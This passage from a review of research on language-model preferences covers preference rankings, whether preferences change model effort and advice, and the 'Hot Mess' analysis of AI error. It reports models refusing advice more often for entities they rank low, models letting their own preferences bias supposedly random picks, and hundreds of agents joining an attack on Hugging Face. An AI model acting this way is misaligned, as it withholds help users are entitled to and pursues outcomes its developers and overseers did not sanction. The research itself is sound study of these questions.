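Swapping which act came first also changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst kind of violation to the second least bad. The order of presentation has no moral significance, whereas a model could reasonably rank principles differently at different levels of severity because the acts differ.

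When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the one-ranking test and the mixture test. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets did.

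A small example shows how averages can create a ranking. Suppose the order of presentation reverses a model's cycle.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Other order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Both orders produce a cycle, but the averages fit the ranking A, B, C. Averaging can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle, as it did with the supervisor's three rankings of meeting places. Researchers therefore need to test a model's consistency in each condition before averaging.

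### Risk, reasoning and decision errors

Language models choose more consistently when the options have only a few, clearly stated features. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models, including proprietary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, choices between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations, such as 5% and 10%. The models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so, and they rejected investments that were worse in both respects.

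Buchanan and Foster also point out that the usual way of generating text is a random utility model. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score and picks one by the Boltzmann rule. Scores of this kind therefore always fit the model's choice probabilities for a single question. The assumption of consistency restricts the model's choices only if it requires an option to keep its relative score when the question changes.

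A single utility function often did not describe the models' preferences. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change its score. Adding a third investment that nobody should want could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. If a model favours A over B by 3 to 1, adding such an option should leave those odds unchanged. These shifts usually didn't alter the ranking, and they affected which option a model chose only when two were nearly tied.

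Reasoning may also make a model's choices more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied these axioms more often. Some of the tasks stated a clear goal, so part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic. Reasoning doesn't guarantee consistency either. DeepSeek-R1 14B reasons before it answers, but it still needed the most rankings for the moral dilemmas.

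Tak and colleagues found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, nearly always took a gamble when the gamble's expected value was higher than the sure payment. It almost never gambled when prompts described it as afraid, and it gambled more when they described it as angry, even if the gamble was worth less than the sure payment. A utility function fitted under one of these prompts would predict the model's choices badly under the others.

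Poor planning may make choices look inconsistent even when the preferences behind them are consistent. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated preferences and decision-making together from play in three games about shared resources. Their utility function covers a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their decision model allows a player to discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat earlier moves or choose at random.

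An observer who assumed that players plan perfectly might conclude that an impatient player cared little about the group, just as an observer who ignored Nina's impatience would conclude that she preferred doughnuts.

Models that allowed for errors of this kind predicted new choices better than models that assumed perfect planning. A model fitted to one game also helped to predict play in the other games, which suggests that some of the preferences were stable. But preferences that Abels and colleagues estimated from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the language models played. The division between preferences and errors still depends on which errors the researchers allow for, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies.

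### Why the results can all hold

The studies differ in which models they tested, what the models chose between, and what counted as consistent.

| Study | Models | Options | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o and 22 others | 500 varied outcomes | Scores predict most averaged answers |
| Chawla and colleagues | Seven open models, up to 35 billion parameters | Cities, isotopes, jokes, moral dilemmas | One ranking with equal noise explains all rates |
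| Ford and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three others | Flights, apartments, hotels | Dollar values agree across questions |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and four others, without reasoning | Violations of seven principles | No cycle anywhere in a set |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve, some proprietary | Investments with two features | Six tests, including transitivity |

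Many sets can fail a stricter test even when few triples form cycles, because a set of seven principles contains 35 triples and one cycle is enough to fail the whole set. If each triple had an independent 1% chance of forming a cycle, 30% of sets would contain at least one. At a 2.5% chance, 59% would. Real triples share pairs, so they aren't independent, but the calculation shows that 24 failures among the 60 sets don't by themselves contradict a cycle rate of 1% or 2%.

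The choice of options also matters. A list that includes a coffee mug, $5,000 and a major discovery in physics contains many easy comparisons, which a model can get right without a stable view about close ones. By contrast, the acts in a set about moral wrongs are all roughly similar in severity.

Ford and colleagues require more than a consistent ranking, because their dollar amounts have to add up. A model could always put the same hotel first and still fail their test by valuing the difference at $40 in one answer and $120 in another. It could choose a hotel consistently, but not decide consistently how much extra to pay for it.

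Mixtures of rankings predicted better than a single ranking in one study and usually failed in another, but both results can hold because the studies ran different tests. Chawla and colleagues compared the prediction errors of mixtures and single rankings on data that combined several prompts and both orders. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture fitted exact probabilities from a single order. When they averaged over orders and levels of severity, a mixture did fit for most of their language models.

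Ford and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence in these studies on recent proprietary models, and they found clear inconsistencies in dollar values. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the models that Wasson and colleagues tested, but they had to switch its reasoning off. They could not test Claude because Anthropic does not reveal the probabilities they needed. Chawla and colleagues tested only fairly small open models. None of these later studies repeated the test with 500 outcomes, so they don't show whether the trend towards consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found has continued since GPT-4o.

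## Whether fitted preferences guide what models do

Even if one ranking fits a language model's choices perfectly, it only summarises which options the model named when asked. People who would rather save elephants than cockroaches usually work harder for the elephants, but a model might name the elephants every time and still work equally hard for either. Researchers have therefore tested whether fitted rankings predict anything besides more answers of the same kind. Whether more capable systems pursue goals more steadily is a separate question, because a system could have a firm ranking that it never acts on, or work steadily on any task it receives without having many other preferences.

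### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first ran the same kind of test as Mazeika and colleagues. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, as Ackerman notes in *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment. If the models also worked harder for the people they favoured, users would have reason to worry.

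Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's piece won. For each comparison, the model wrote two pieces on the same subject, one for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. For example, GPT-5.4 mini might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another to save one king cobra. Three other language models judged which piece was better, or called a tie, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

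Zhou and Ackerman used the same method to compare other pairs of prompts. The table shows how often the first version won, leaving out ties.

| First version | Second version | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
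| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a model its preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, overall or for any single model on any task. The appeal for effort shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell, but it doesn't show that the models wanted anything, since companies train them to follow instructions. The harmful outcomes, such as research on biological weapons, show that a sponsor's promise could affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before that comparison.

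A reader of Ackerman's post asked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. They probably weren't, because the appeal for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, while pieces written for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result. The preferred outcome also didn't win reliably more often when the model ranked it much further above the other.

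The null result does not rule out an effect. The judges called a tie in 4,535 of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. The interval is also consistent with a small effect, in which the preferred outcome wins up to 53.6% of the decided comparisons.

Most of the low-ranked outcomes were also good ones, such as saving one Norwegian instead of 60 Ethiopians. A conscientious human writer might do equally good work for low- and high-ranked outcomes. Preferences might matter more when a model dislikes an outcome. At the largest gaps in the rankings, the preferred outcome won significantly more often, but Ackerman attributes this entirely to the policies. Models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low, and most of the models ranked a total ban on abortion among their bottom three. The harmful outcomes had a similar effect, but Zhou and Ackerman chose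 them because companies had probably trained models to avoid them, and did not fit a ranking to them.

Another reader suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes did change the writing, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models seldom expressed doubt in their written reasoning. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a model that doubts the sponsor exists might still avoid helping to fund a weapon.

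The choice of tasks also limits the result. Ackerman reports that a strong appeal for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers used writing tasks, where it did. They left out the most advanced models because of the cost. Ackerman concludes that people should assume language models lack desires until there is evidence that they have them. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a consistent ranking is not by itself evidence that a model will work harder for what it ranks first.

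### Advice, refusals and persistence

Preferences may influence what a model recommends even if they don't improve its work. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models from two unnamed companies. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and also had it rank 36 of the recipients. The two methods gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

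In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to give money to. The models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused to give advice more often when the question involved entities they ranked low. No prompt told them to act on their preferences.

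The link with advice is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions. The models were also told in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to give their own view. The refusals have a clearer practical consequence, because a user who gets one will seldom know that the model would have answered if the charity had been different.

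Slama and colleagues then tested whether preferences affect how well a model performs. They gave the models 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages, and said that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, but by less than one percentage point. One of them scored 89.5% for the entities it most preferred and 88.9% for those it least preferred. A third model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear link. On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and cybersecurity puzzles, preferences made no significant difference for any model, though the researchers had too few trials to detect a small effect.

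In the games that Abels and colleagues studied, predictions based on standard tests were wrong even in the last round, when there were no later moves to plan for. They were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would end up with, and poor planning can't explain that error.

Other experiments did find effects on behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and, in separate conversations, to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick activities it had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.82. Giving it a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to use the time after seeing it. A coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.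 The models' ratings of what would be best for the friends were similar to their own preferences, so they may have been picking what they thought was best for the friends.

Betley and colleagues also tested persistence. They told models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts. Models tried more often for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory, and a model may also stop early because a payment looks suspicious. But it shows that the null result for writing doesn't hold for every kind of effort.

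How much a task leaves the model to decide could explain most of these results. A request for advice, a random pick or a failing payment leaves much more open than a request for the best possible essay, so even a slight preference can change the outcome. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when they are working on a user's task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by varying how much a task leaves to the model while keeping the incentive the same.

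Fitted preferences may also depend on the persona a model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a pattern of internal activity in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracks which tasks the models choose, even as different prompts change those choices. The fitted preferences therefore seem to reflect something inside the model as well as the wording of one question. But if a new persona changes the preferences, a ranking fitted under the old one will predict poorly what the model does.

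### Steady errors and scattered errors

A model can also pursue a goal steadily or unsteadily, whatever its preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

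Bias is how far the average attempt falls from the target, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out.

Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass one test. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. The older model passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.2, its bias² is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

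| Model | Pass rate | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| Newer | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The newer model fails a quarter as often as the older one, but its error-incoherence is four times as high. With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it can rise when a model improves a lot.

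This measure also doesn't detect contradictory preferences. The taxi passenger who pays to go round the same three cities every day has a cycle of preferences, but he makes the same mistake each time, so his error-incoherence is 0. A student who wants only the right answer but makes random arithmetic mistakes could score close to 1. Trends in error-incoherence therefore don't test Yudkowsky's prediction that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies.

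Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software bugs, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. For multiple-choice questions they used a logarithmic version of the same split, and other versions gave similar results.

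Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or the number of actions they took, in every setting. Questions that take longer are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was nearly the same. The question's difficulty therefore can't fully explain the pattern, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes scattered errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

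Averaging the answers from several attempts helped more. It divided the variance by the number of attempts but left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo a payment or a file deletion and try again.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, because bias shrank faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. The pattern was clearer when the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger of these models again reduced bias faster than variance. They seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

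Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is hard to infer from their tasks. They believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way, so the experiments provide little evidence about a model that learned a wrong goal in training. They accept that if training does reward the wrong thing, steady error could become the main kind of failure as models improve.

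### Criticism of the measure

On LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper blurs its technical sense of "incoherence" with the ordinary one, and that its experiments could not justify conclusions about future alignment whatever their results. The first complaint seems right about the risk of misreading. Someone who hears that AI is becoming "more incoherent" would not guess that the newer model in the example above counts as more incoherent because it passes the test more often. The second complaint may go too far, since evidence that errors scatter over long tasks is at least relevant to how agents will fail.

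*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that some of the results also fit a plausible explanation unrelated to the models being tested, so they can't support conclusions about those models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that one number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. For example, averaging several attempts would help with random slips but might hide a misunderstanding that appears in only some of them.

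### Steady pursuit without one utility function

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* asks how agents could be growing more incoherent when AI companies are competing to make them work coherently for longer. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has measured rapid growth in the length of tasks agents can complete. In August 2026, it also reported that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

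An agent can complete long tasks even if its error-incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is high. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any failure ruins it. An agent that fails 1% of the time at each step finishes 37% of the time, and reducing the failure rate to 0.1% raises that to 90%. The remaining failures could all be random slips, so error-incoherence might not fall. Finishing a long task depends on the total amount of error and on whether the agent notices and corrects its mistakes.

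The attack is harder to reconcile with the view that harmful failures will mostly resemble accidents, because many agents worked towards an outcome that their developers did not want. One incident can't show how common this is compared with scattered failures, but a safety plan that relied on agents losing track of their goals would be unsafe.

Neither kind of evidence shows that an agent has one utility function. An agent that spends ten hours repairing a program clearly favours a working program over a broken one during that time, but it may have taken that goal from its instructions and might pursue a conflicting one tomorrow. Its success also doesn't show how it would weigh the user's money against the user's time, or whether it would put the same price on a hotel room in two differently worded questions. GPT-5.5 gave different prices in the experiments of Ford and colleagues. To show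 that one utility function guides an agent, researchers would have to check that it makes consistent trade-offs between its aims across many different tasks.
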